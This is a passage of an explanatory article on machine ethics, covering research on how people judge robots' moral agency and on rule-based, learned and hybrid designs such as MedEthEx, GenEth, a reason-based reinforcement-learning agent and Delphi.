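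Suppose a nurse or a robot accidentally gives a resident a double dose, and people perceive maximum harm and no intention (H = 1, I = 0). The wrongness score is 0.365 for the nurse, 0.413 for a high-agency robot and 0.578 for a low-agency robot. If people see the double dose as fully intentional (I = 1), the scores are 0.963, 0.945 and 0.800. In both cases, greater perceived agency brings judgements of the robot closer to those of the nurse, because people condemn the robot less for an accident and more for deliberate harm. Over all combinations of harm and intention, the average distance from the human formula was 0.0298 for high-agency machines and 0.0675 for low-agency ones.

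Describing the machine as able to feel had no robust effect. All three estimates for experience changed direction when the researchers used a second statistical method, and none was significant under both methods, so they left experience out of their final formulas. Bigman and Gray likewise found that people were no more willing to let a machine decide when it seemed more capable of feeling. Together, these results weaken the case for giving machines emotions to win acceptance, though Zhang and colleagues did not rule out that particular feelings, such as guilt and remorse, might matter.

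Designers who want people to see more agency in machines would start from a low level. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other entities. They thought AI systems had more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants, and that ChatGPT was no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock.

Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, tested whether people who see more of a mind in a humanoid robot also judge it to be more moral and more trustworthy. The research examined first impressions of robots that were not doing anything of moral significance. One study confirmed that the three judgements occur together, but the overall evidence from three studies was mixed. A rise in perceived agency is therefore not enough to show that trust has also risen.

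### Which cues researchers have tested on moral decisions

Experiments on machines that make or recommend moral decisions have examined tone, appearance and perceived mind. The experiments on response time and visible deliberation used predictions and reasoning problems instead of moral decisions.

| Cue | What the agent did | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Response time (Efendić and colleagues) | A human or an algorithm made predictions | Accuracy and willingness to use the prediction |
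| Deliberation (De Neys and Raoelison) | A human solved reasoning problems | Quality of reasoning and willingness to follow advice |
| Tone (Zhang and Zhao) | A chatbot gave a recommendation in a moral dilemma | Moral agency, moral emotion and trust |
| Human-like features (Waytz and colleagues) | A car drove itself | Trust |
| Human-like face (Laakasuo and colleagues) | A human or a robot decided a moral dilemma | How moral the decision was |
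| Described agency and experience (Zhang and colleagues) | A human or a machine did something harmful or offensive | Wrongness, harm and intention |

Zhang and Zhao's experiment is the only one in the table that measured trust in a machine that had taken a position on a moral question, in this case an artificial moral advisor. Testing response time in the same way would not be difficult. Participants could watch a care robot refuse the doctor's order about the jam, either at once or after a pause, and then rate its ability and sincerity separately. A pause might well make the robot seem less capable but more conscientious, which a single question about trust would not reveal.

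## How are machines built on the rationalist model?

A care robot that pauses and offers reasons may seem to have deliberated when it has not. In line with the rationalist model, some designers have tried to build machines that actually deliberate.

### Top-down and bottom-up design

Engineers call it top-down design when they give a machine explicit moral principles, and bottom-up design when they let it learn moral responses from examples or experience. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) liken top-down systems, which follow rules of logic, to the slow, analytical thinking described in dual-process theory, and bottom-up systems, which learn statistical associations, to the quick, opaque kind. On this view, top-down design resembles the rationalist model and bottom-up design the intuitionist one.

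The psychological models match the design terms only loosely, because the models concern what happens when someone makes a judgement, while the terms concern where a machine's standards come from. A program can learn an explicit principle from examples and then reason from it. Conversely, developers can train a neural network on a written list of principles until it cites them in its answers. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) object in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that such a network still applies its principles through opaque computation, so nobody can check whether the principle it cites determined the answer.

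### Learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began with utilitarianism because it turns moral questions into arithmetic. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their program JEREMY. The user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person affected, from +2 to −2, and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. For example, pressing a resident to take her medicine would very probably annoy her a little (−1 × 0.8) and might well please her daughter a great deal (+2 × 0.5). The total is 0.2, so JEREMY would recommend pressing her over an alternative that affects nobody, which scores 0.

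Anderson and colleagues dropped this approach because, by the same arithmetic, it could be right to kill one person to save five. Most ethicists reject that verdict, and it can also make people trust a decision-maker less. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross left it to intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, but Anderson and colleagues wanted a procedure and used machine learning to find one.

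MedEthEx is an artificial moral advisor for health workers. It deals with cases in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment the worker has recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx considers three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

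In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic for an infection that will probably kill him without it, because his religion forbids medicines. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for preventing harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for respecting autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists thought the worker should accept the refusal, since the decision was fully the patient's own. Subtracting the scores of the worse action, trying again, from those of the better one gives −4, −4 and +3.

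MedEthEx learned from this case and three others. The numbers show how far each duty favours the better action.

| Case | Better action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A patient believes a false rumour and refuses medicine that would only ease some symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
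| A patient with incurable cancer denies being ill and refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| A patient, probably depressed, refuses simple surgery for a facial growth that has ruined his social life | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The team also gave MedEthEx each case with the two actions swapped, as an example of a wrong answer. The program then used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. If H, G and A are the differences for preventing harm, doing good and autonomy, the learned rule prefers an action to its alternative when at least one of these conditions holds:

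- A ≥ 3
- H ≥ −1, G ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
- G ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

Under this rule, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose the patient a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the decision. Four cases were enough to settle all 18 possible combinations of harm, benefit and autonomy.

Suppose the care-home resident refuses her heart drug because she wrongly believes it makes her forgetful. Her decision is not fully autonomous and the harm could be severe, so trying again has H = 4, G = 0 and A = −2. This meets the condition H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2, so the robot should try again. If the same false belief makes her refuse a vitamin tablet that would do her a little good, the numbers match the rumour case, and the robot should accept her refusal. If she understands the risk and refuses the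 heart drug freely, accepting has A = 3, and the robot should accept her refusal however great the harm.

A simpler program that gave each duty a fixed weight and added up the results could not match the ethicists' verdicts. Let the weights be h, g and a. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(h + g). The chemotherapy case requires 2(h + g) > 2a, and therefore 4(h + g) > 4a. Together these require 3a > 4a, which is impossible for any positive weight. The ethicists treated full autonomy as close to a veto, which a logical rule can express.

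The rule works only if somebody has already scored the case. A decision counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free from outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. MedEthEx asks its user about these conditions. A care robot acting alone would have to tell an irrational fear from a reasonable one by listening to the resident, which the learned rule does not help it do. Anderson and colleagues began with an advisor partly because people could supply such information. They also guessed that the public would more readily accept a machine that advises than one that acts, which fits Bigman and Gray's later finding that people object less to machines in an advisory role.

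### Extending the method to other dilemmas

In MedEthEx, the designers chose the duties in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a program that builds up its list of duties in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is better and names the features that matter. If two cases have the same recorded features but opposite verdicts, they must differ in some way the ethicist has not yet mentioned, and GenEth needs either a new feature or a finer scale for an existing one.

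One GenEth example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an obstacle, and the ethicist thinks the car should not interfere. GenEth starts with a rule that accepts every answer and tightens it only enough to exclude the wrong one. Here it requires that the better action not be much worse for the driver's autonomy. In the next case, the driver weaves in and out of the lane for no reason, and the car should take over. The existing rule does not allow this, so GenEth adds an alternative condition under which an action is also better if it does more to keep the car in its lane.

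After six cases, the principle had five alternative conditions. Roughly, the car should stay in its lane, avoid collisions and harm to people, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be speeding to save a life. These conditions can still conflict in a case that GenEth was not given. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a bale of hay, and the automatic control would stay in the lane and hit it. Taking control would keep the car in its lane, but leaving the driver in control would avoid a collision. Either condition is sufficient on its own, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine the principle, but a designer cannot know in advance which cases it still needs.

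To evaluate GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. The cases GenEth had learned from supplied 60% of the questions. The ethicists disagreed with it most about refused treatment, the dilemma closest to the care robot's.

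Anderson and Anderson call this an Ethical Turing Test, which measures whether experts agree with the program's verdicts. They did not ask patients or drivers whether they would trust the program. Such people might care that GenEth can trace a decision to the condition that produced it, and that condition to the cases it is based on. A robot could then tell a resident which earlier judgement it was following.

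### Testing a plan against principles

Kim and colleagues object to learning principles from ethicists' verdicts, because irrelevant factors sway ethicists' intuitions much as they sway other people's. More generally, they argue that facts about what people do or approve of cannot by themselves show what anyone ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist messages, and soon produced its own. Kim and colleagues therefore take their principles from deontological ethics and use machine learning only to find out facts.

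They assess action plans, each of which consists of an action and the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. From each principle they derive a test proposition, a statement that must be true if the plan is to be permissible. One principle, which goes back to Kant, requires that an agent's reasons still make sense if everyone acts on them. If C stands for the reasons and A for the action, the test proposition for agent a is:

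a can rationally believe that the following is possible: (every agent x does A whenever C applies to x) and C applies to a and a does A

Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren whenever it would shorten the journey, even without an emergency. C is "the siren gets this ambulance there sooner" and A is "use the siren". If every ambulance driver did this, other drivers would probably ignore sirens, and sirens would no longer save time. C would then be false, so the three parts could not all be true and the plan fails the test. For Kim and colleagues, observation has to settle whether drivers would ignore the sirens.

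The same test applies to the pills in the jam. The robot's reasons might be that the resident refuses her pills and will eat them in jam without suspecting anything. If every carer did this for those reasons, residents would learn to suspect the jam, and the second reason would no longer hold. The result depends on how the designer states the reasons. For example, a plan to use the siren only in emergencies could pass. Kim and colleagues therefore require the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action, so a designer may not add irrelevant details to make a plan pass.

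Another of their principles forbids plans that are incompatible with other people's permissible plans, unless those people have given informed consent. Under this principle, a driver should brake when a pedestrian runs in front of the car, even if another car is following closely. The following driver might still avoid a crash, but the pedestrian cannot carry out any plans if the first car does not stop. A plan passes this test if it leaves others unharmed in at least one possible outcome, however unlikely. The test may therefore give too little weight to the probability that people in the second car will be hurt.

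The last requirement does depend on probabilities. A plan must produce at least as much expected benefit as any other available plan that satisfies the other two principles. To check this, a machine would have to predict the results of every alternative for everyone affected, with no obvious point at which to stop. Rautenbach and Keet (2020) point out in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* that using Kant's test instead of utilitarianism also takes a great deal of computation, because the machine has to work out what a whole world would be like if everyone acted in a certain way. Machine learning can supply facts about the present world, but there are no data on a world in which, for example, every carer hides pills in jam.

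Rautenbach and Keet also object to building a machine on any single theory, since its decisions will offend people who hold another. They propose a standard format for describing ethical theories, so that a machine can switch to the one its owner holds. Kim and colleagues give public opinion a smaller role. They accept that people may expect different conduct from machines than from humans, and that these expectations can affect whether a plan passes their tests, for instance by changing what a machine implicitly promises. But they treat the expectations only as facts to consider in the tests, and do not count a plan as permissible just because it is popular.

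Kim and colleagues worked through their examples on paper and did not engineer a system. Their method needs a rule-based system for ethical decisions, because its tests apply only to explicit plans. It also needs a way to recognise when the conditions in a plan apply, such as when a person is about to step into the road or a turned head means refusal. No rule defines these conditions in terms of what a camera records. This is a good reason to combine rules with machine learning, which is much better at recognising such patterns.

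### An agent that learns reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) proposed combining explicit moral reasons with reinforcement learning. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first version and tested it in simple simulated worlds. The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. Someone may be standing on the bridge, and the agent will push them into the river if it walks into them. Someone else may fall in from the shore and will drown unless the agent pulls them out.

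A designer could simply reward the agent for rescues and punish it for pushing people. But it would then weigh these numbers against each other and against the reward for delivery, and nobody could read off why it had chosen one action over another. Dargasz's agent keeps its reasons in a separate module, as rules that link a fact to an obligation:

someone is in the water → rescue them

someone is on the bridge → do not push them off

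The module can also rank one rule above another. This way of reasoning comes from the philosopher John Horty, who treats such rules as defaults that hold unless a higher-ranked rule defeats them.

At each step, the module finds the rules that apply to the facts present and checks whether any single move would comply with all of them. If so, all the obligations hold. Otherwise, the rules conflict, and a higher-ranked rule overrides any lower-ranked rule it contradicts. If the agent has not yet learned a ranking, it chooses between the conflicting rules at random.

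The obligation then limits what the agent may do. If it only has to avoid pushing someone, a filter called a moral shield removes the dangerous moves. For example, when the agent stands just above a person on the bridge, the shield removes "down" but leaves "left", "right", "up", "wait" and "pull out". The agent then picks whichever remaining move best serves the delivery. If it has to rescue someone, it suspends the delivery, and a separately trained network steers it towards the person in the water.

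The agent starts with no moral rules and learns them from a moral judge. Suppose that one person is drowning and another blocks the bridge, so the quickest way to reach the drowning person is to push past. The agent has already learned to rescue people and not to push them, but it has not ranked these rules. It happens to follow the rule against pushing and moves left. The judge replies that the agent should have followed the obligation to rescue, because someone is in the water. The agent then ranks the rescue rule above the rule against pushing, and in later conflicts of this kind it goes to the rescue. People correct one another in a similar way, so a human could easily act as the judge, but in the experiments the judge was a program with fixed rules.

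Dargasz then ran 1,000 tests. The agent delivered the package every time. Someone fell into the water in 631 of the tests, and the agent always carried out the rescue. It found its duties in conflict 44 times and pushed people off the bridge 44 times, as expected from the ranking.

The tests also showed that the agent could know a duty and still fail to carry it out. The judge counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a breach, but the agent had learned only to avoid the push itself. The judge also expected it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it had learned to rescue the nearest person. In one scenario it pushed someone into the river on its way to a rescue, then pulled that person out before going on. The agent had learned its reasons from the judge, but its networks had learned what "rescue" meant in practice from a separate reward.

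In another world, a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. An agent that had learned its delivery route without the shield kept trying to cross the blocked bridge, and the shield kept stopping it, so it delivered nothing in 1,000 tests. When Dargasz trained it with the shield in place, it learned to use the other bridge and delivered every package. Designers therefore cannot always add moral limits to a finished machine and expect it to do its job.

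The simulation also told the agent directly whether someone was on the bridge or in the water, so the agent did not have to recognise this itself. Because its ranking was fixed, it did not have to compute consequences either. It ranked rescue first whether or not the person on the bridge was likely to survive a fall. Horty's theory allows rankings that depend on further reasons, but the designer would then need rules for when each ranking applies. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) counts reliance on rules among the recurring weaknesses of this field and argues for training machines in virtues.

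### The case for trusting such a machine

Dargasz argues that this design would make a machine morally trustworthy in a limited sense. A machine has no human-like motives, but this agent always takes a drowning person into account, and its design forces it to act on the obligation it derives. People can also inspect its reasons, so they can form accurate expectations of what it will do. If the reasons are sound, Dargasz expects people to judge the agent favourably.

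Most of this argument concerns whether the machine deserves trust. The claim that people would trust it is a prediction that Dargasz did not test on people. Myers and Everett's study gives it some indirect support, since participants most trusted the advisor that gave the same verdict every time. But that advisor always refused to sacrifice anyone. Someone who inspected the bridge agent would learn that it will reliably push one person into a river to reach another, and might trust it less.

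Jahn and colleagues see it as a main advantage of explicit reasons that people can object to them. Their architecture, GRACE, places a moral module like Dargasz's around almost any AI agent, including a language model, and adds a guard that blocks forbidden actions. Their example is a therapy assistant that must keep a patient's secrets but may have to break confidence if the patient is in danger. A clinician who thought the assistant had broken confidence too readily could find the reason it acted on, dispute it and correct how the reasons are ranked. Unlike a justification requested after a decision, that reason determined which actions the assistant could take. Jahn and colleagues have working prototypes for reinforcement learning and for language models, but leave the empirical evaluation of GRACE to future work.

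## How are machines built on the intuitionist model?

Dargasz's bridge agent can take a consideration into account only after a judge has stated it as a reason. In Haidt's intuitionist model, people usually reach their verdicts without first stating reasons, so a designer who accepts the model can leave the reasons out too. The designer collects people's verdicts on many situations and builds a machine that predicts their verdicts on new ones, without deriving them from a theory such as utilitarianism.

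Such a designer has to decide which verdicts to collect. A nurse's immediate response to the pills in the jam may partly reflect her dislike of the colleague who hid them, and may differ from her considered response once she has the facts and has set that dislike aside. The designer must also decide whether to copy only the verdicts or also the quick process that produces them.

### Which intuitions should count?

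Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose that the values AI systems follow should come from the public's moral intuitions, filtered by researchers. They reject two simpler procedures. If a committee of experts chose the principles, they argue, it might overlook how much people disagree, and general principles rarely settle the conflicts that arise in practice. If designers tried to satisfy as many individual preferences as possible, they might build in the prejudices of the majority.

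Proponents of the intuitionist model want to build machines from moral intuitions, which they define by three features. A moral intuition has moral content, such as that an act is wrong or permissible. It is automatic, meaning fast, effortless and involuntary. It is also strong, meaning the person feels confident about it. A buyer's wish for a car that protects its passengers above all is only a preference, so it does not count as a moral intuition. Neither does a hesitant guess or a conclusion reached by working through an argument.

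Cecchini and colleagues give a reason for each feature. Moral content matters because, according to research they cite, people in very different cultures regard cooperative behaviour as good. People who answer a moral question should therefore look for solutions that suit others as well as themselves. Because intuitions are automatic, people without training in ethics can take part. Strong judgements tend to stay the same over time, so they are more likely to reflect what someone really values.

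Intuitions about particular cases and about general principles both count. Someone may find it obvious that torturing a cat for fun is wrong, and equally obvious that AI should not discriminate. People agree more about general principles, but these are vague, and particular cases can test them. For example, the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers forbids discrimination by age, yet many people would save the young before the old in an unavoidable car accident. Cecchini and colleagues give neither kind of intuition automatic priority.

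In their procedure, researchers first collect intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. They might warn participants that the wording of a problem can sway them, ask them to consider the opposite answer, or show them images that contradict a racial stereotype. Next, they look for reasons that would justify the intuitions and ask others to criticise those reasons, because others are usually better at finding the flaws. Finally, political institutions decide between the views that remain.

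Some conflicts should remain after the first two steps. Cecchini and colleagues call a conflict reasonable if the two intuitions support different cooperative uses of AI, neither comes from bias or self-interest, and good reasons support both. One example is whether self-driving technology should mainly serve public transport, which would help people who cannot afford cars, or private cars, which give their owners more freedom. More research would not settle this question, so they leave it to democratic politics and think Europe and the United States might decide differently.

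The obvious objection is that biased intuitions will produce a biased machine. Cecchini and colleagues reply that the experiments and the search for reasons remove much of the bias. A critic can then object that researchers who decide what counts as bias are introducing their own values without saying so. Cecchini and colleagues accept that some values are unavoidable, and prefer to rely openly on human dignity and ordinary standards of rationality, which liberal democracies and science already presuppose. Laboratory answers may also not reflect real life, but they reply that virtual reality can make the situations more realistic.

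The filtering creates a difficulty for their argument about trust. They warn that people may distrust and refuse to use machines whose goals conflict with their moral preferences. But a machine that follows filtered intuitions will sometimes disagree with people whose intuitions have not been filtered. For example, a family that would favour the more likeable of two residents might dislike a care robot that treats both alike. The family could then trust the robot less, even though the filter may have made it more trustworthy.

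### Three evaluations in one judgement

To explain why intuitions conflict, Cecchini and colleagues draw partly on the agent-deed-consequence model, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine introduced in 2014. In this model, people break the hard question of whether something is morally acceptable into three easier evaluations, which they make mostly without noticing. They assess the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself, and its consequences, and then combine the results. Each evaluation corresponds to a tradition in ethics: virtue ethics stresses character, deontology the act, and consequentialism the outcome.

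If the three evaluations are all positive or all negative, the overall judgement is too. In mixed cases, two evaluations may outweigh the third. Most people think lying is wrong, for example, but accept a lie to a killer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. The deed is bad, but the liar means well and saves a life.

In *Deciphering moral intuition* (2018), Dubljević, Sattler and Racine tested the model directly for the first time. They wrote eight versions of a story about a man who steps on a bloody needle and learns from his doctor that he may have syphilis. The versions differ in whether he has been loyal or unfaithful to his wife, whether he tells her about the doctor's suspicion or lies, and whether, two weeks later, it turns out to be a false alarm or he is ill and she has the first symptoms. In the first experiment, 525 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how morally acceptable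 the man's conduct was in every version.

In the second experiment, each of 786 people read one version of that story and one version of a story with higher stakes, in which a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. Depending on the version, a passenger who teaches martial arts wants to protect the others or to keep the jewels. He calms the thief or cripples him with a blow, and the other people on board survive or die.

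The table shows the estimated rating when all three components are negative, and how many points each component adds when it becomes positive.

| | Syphilis, first experiment | Syphilis, second experiment | Hijacking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating with all three negative | 1.74 | 1.12 | 4.56 |
| Good agent | +1.86 | +2.05 | +0.50 |
| Good deed | +4.44 | +4.17 | +1.46 |
| Good consequences | +0.55 | +1.21 | +2.93 |

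All three components mattered in both stories, but their weights differed. Telling the truth mattered most in the syphilis story, while survival mattered most in the plane story. Participants' sex, age, education and social status made no significant difference, but all of them came from one Western society.

The components also affected one another. In the first experiment, when the syphilis story ended badly, telling the truth added about 5.2 points for a loyal husband but only 4.0 for an unfaithful one. Interviews before the experiments suggest why. Some people who read about a loyal husband who lied suspected that he had never had the chance to cheat, so the deed changed their evaluation of the agent.

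Two good components did not always outweigh a bad one. In a version of the story where nobody was ill, a loyal husband who lied scored about 4.0, well below the midpoint of 5.5. Whether the husband was honest almost determined the score by itself in this story.

The experiments are better evidence about which features people consider than about how they consider them. Dubljević and colleagues did not put participants under time pressure, and asked them to take "all circumstances into consideration". Someone who weighed the three components slowly and deliberately could have given the same ratings.

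### A self-driving van at a red light

Cecchini and colleagues suggest how the model applies to self-driving cars. The agent component covers the car's driving style and reliability, the deed is whether it obeys traffic rules, and the consequence is whether there is an accident. Suppose that a care home's self-driving van, which normally drives carefully, reaches a red light late at night. A simple version of the model predicts how acceptable people will find what it does:

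rating = starting value + (agent weight × A) + (deed weight × D) + (consequence weight × C)

A, D and C are each 1 if that component is good and 0 if it is bad. Nobody measured the weights for this case, so the example uses those from the second experiment and leaves out how the components affect one another.

| What the van does | Weights from the syphilis story | Weights from the hijacking story |
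|---|---|---|
| Stops, and nobody is hurt | 8.55 | 9.45 |
| Runs the light, and nobody is hurt | 4.38 | 7.99 |
| Runs the light and injures a cyclist | 3.17 | 5.06 |

Only the deed changes between the first two rows. With the syphilis weights, running the light lowers the rating by 4.17 points and turns approval into disapproval, although no harm results. With the hijacking weights, it lowers the rating by 1.46 points and people still approve.

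Now suppose that a resident in the van is having a stroke and will survive only if the van runs the light. The syphilis weights give 4.38 for running it and 7.34 for stopping, so the van would stop and the resident would die. The hijacking weights give 7.99 for running it and 6.52 for stopping, so the van would run it. A designer would therefore need different weights for different kinds of situation, and the van would have to recognise which kind it was in. It would also have to estimate the consequences before acting, whereas the participants learned how each story ended.

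### Delphi

A designer can train a neural network to find patterns in people's verdicts instead of choosing components and weights. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a system of this kind from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. A user typed in a short description of an action, and Delphi returned a brief verdict such as "it's rude".

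Jiang and colleagues took the idea from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for the patterns they share. They thought this suited machines, which were poor at applying abstract principles to messy situations. It also meant they did not have to choose principles on which society has not agreed.

Delphi's data set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million examples drawn from earlier collections. Most come from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday situations from sources such as the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers wrote rules of thumb for these situations, for instance that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Social Chemistry has 292,000 of these rules. People made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements,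 because the researchers multiplied the examples by turning statements into questions, adding context and reversing verdicts to create statements that Delphi should reject.

Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. An intermediate version, UNICORN, was trained further on common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on knowing, for example, that a live socket is dangerous. The researchers then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about three days.

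Training of this kind typically adjusts the parameters to make the following sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(j | s)

Here p(j | s) is the probability that the network gives to the recorded judgement j for situation s, and the sum is over all the examples. If the worker wrote "it's rude", the example adds 0.11 to the sum when the network gives that judgement a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives it 0.1. The formula rewards matching the worker's judgement but doesn't take into account the worker's reasons for it.

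Delphi could still respond to small changes in context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. To measure its accuracy, the researchers asked online workers whether its judgements of 1,000 situations it had not seen in training were plausible. Delphi scored 92.8%, against 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 when given no examples. GPT-4 later scored 79.5%. Delphi's score mainly showed that it agreed with the kind of people who had supplied its training data. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

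### What the public found

The researchers put Delphi online in October 2021, and people sent it more than four million queries. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Its answers also seemed to favour the rich. It rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and rated it wasteful only at $15 billion. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept conditions before asking a question.

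Jiang and colleagues reported many failures in their own system. It judged that practising the drums was okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat cruel if done in secret, but okay "if others don't see it". It also judged that committing genocide was okay "if it creates jobs". Apparently, a phrase that usually accompanies good actions could reverse the verdict on a terrible one. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports similar trouble with illegal acts such as running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry should not.

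The researchers also tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of about 8,000 statements. It rejected 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, and none of those about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said instead that people "should have" each right, Delphi rejected only 0.2%. Some of its errors may therefore have reflected the fact that poor people often cannot exercise their rights.

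### The later versions

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents two improved versions of Delphi. To make the first, Delphi+, the researchers selected 78,131 queries from the public, many about gender, race or other identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. After training on the corrections, Delphi+ rejected 0.7% of the statements about rights, compared with 1.3% for the original. The corrections still came from the public, but the researchers had chosen the topics with justice in mind.

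The second version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. Given the phrase "mass genocide for greater good", it rewords the phrase and splits it into parts, such as the genocide and the greater good. It then collects Delphi's verdict on each and adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill", which the researchers based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. Because some verdicts contradict one another, the program searches for the set that keeps as many as possible with the fewest contradictions, giving extra weight to Delphi's verdict on the whole phrase. A majority vote within that set decides the answer. Delphi-Hybrid rated this phrase negative, whereas Delphi alone had rated it neutral.

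The hybrid version was 3.7% more accurate on a set of morally charged queries that were difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary situations from the Norm Bank. The researchers said that Delphi was not ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions. They concluded that machines can learn a great deal from people's judgements but also need principles to correct shared prejudices. Rawls took a similar view in 1971, arguing that ethical theory must work "from both ends".

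### Whose judgements does the machine copy?

The workers behind the Norm Bank were mainly educated white Americans, as far as the original data sets recorded. Delphi therefore rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. A care robot trained on the same data might misjudge what a resident from another background finds respectful. More varied data would help but would also bring in more disagreement.

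Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that no amount of data would make the method sound. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very accurate because the ox has a weight that somebody can check. Moral questions have no such check, and the majority can be wrong. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a machine that learned from the majority there could adopt the prejudice. Societies have overcome such views through argument and dissent, but a machine that reproduces the current average leaves these out.

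Jiang and colleagues reply that if there are objective moral truths, combining many judgements may bring researchers closer to them, as it does when people guess the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. A prejudice that most people share remains in the average, so Jiang and colleagues also want principles of justice, and Cecchini and colleagues want to remove bias before combining the answers.

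Researchers also disagree about what a verdict from Delphi means. Jiang and colleagues call the system descriptive, because it predicts what people think without endorsing it. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions in many countries. Talat and colleagues object that "it's wrong" is a moral judgement regardless of its source, and that a system that issues such judgements reinforces them.

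Comparing Delphi to a survey works best when a researcher is reading the results. Even then, a survey might show that 60% of people object to hiding pills in jam, whereas Delphi gives one verdict, which doesn't show the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues list as an open question whether a machine could report how opinions divide. Even if it could, a care robot would still have to either hide the pills or refuse. Once the robot acts on a prediction, that prediction becomes its moral standard, even if its designers don't call it one.

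Talat and colleagues also doubt that anyone would be accountable for the network's judgments. The workers judged other situations and do not control how the network applies their answers, and the network itself cannot be held accountable. Talat and colleagues would rather build safety into machines directly, as engineers do with seat belts, which protect people without any ethical reasoning. In Moor's terms, they prefer implicit ethical agents to explicit ones. Cecchini and colleagues would partly address the problem of accountability by having political institutions settle the remaining conflicts, so that citizens could hold somebody responsible.

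### Explanations and trust

The original Delphi can label an action rude but cannot show what led to that answer. Any reasons that a second program supplied would be post hoc. The hybrid version is easier to inspect because a user can see which rules and smaller verdicts supported the result. But many of those smaller verdicts come from Delphi and are no easier to explain than the original system's answers.

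The agent-deed-consequence model allows more natural explanations. A robot that scored the three components separately could tell a resident's daughter that it refused to hide the pills because the deed was deceptive, even though the nurse meant well and the medicine would have helped. This explanation would be accurate only if the scores had determined the decision.

None of this work tested whether people trust a machine more when it matches common moral judgements. The workers who checked Delphi's answers rated whether the answers were plausible, but not whether they would rely on Delphi or think it sincere. Myers and Everett found that agreement with advice strongly predicts trust, which gives some reason to expect that people would trust such a machine more.

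However, Delphi's errors could undo this advantage. In the same research, people had the least trust in the advisor whose verdict depended on an irrelevant detail, as Delphi's verdict on drumming did. A resident might agree with nearly everything such a robot did and still lose confidence in it after one absurd decision.

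## How do designers combine intuition and reasoning in one machine?

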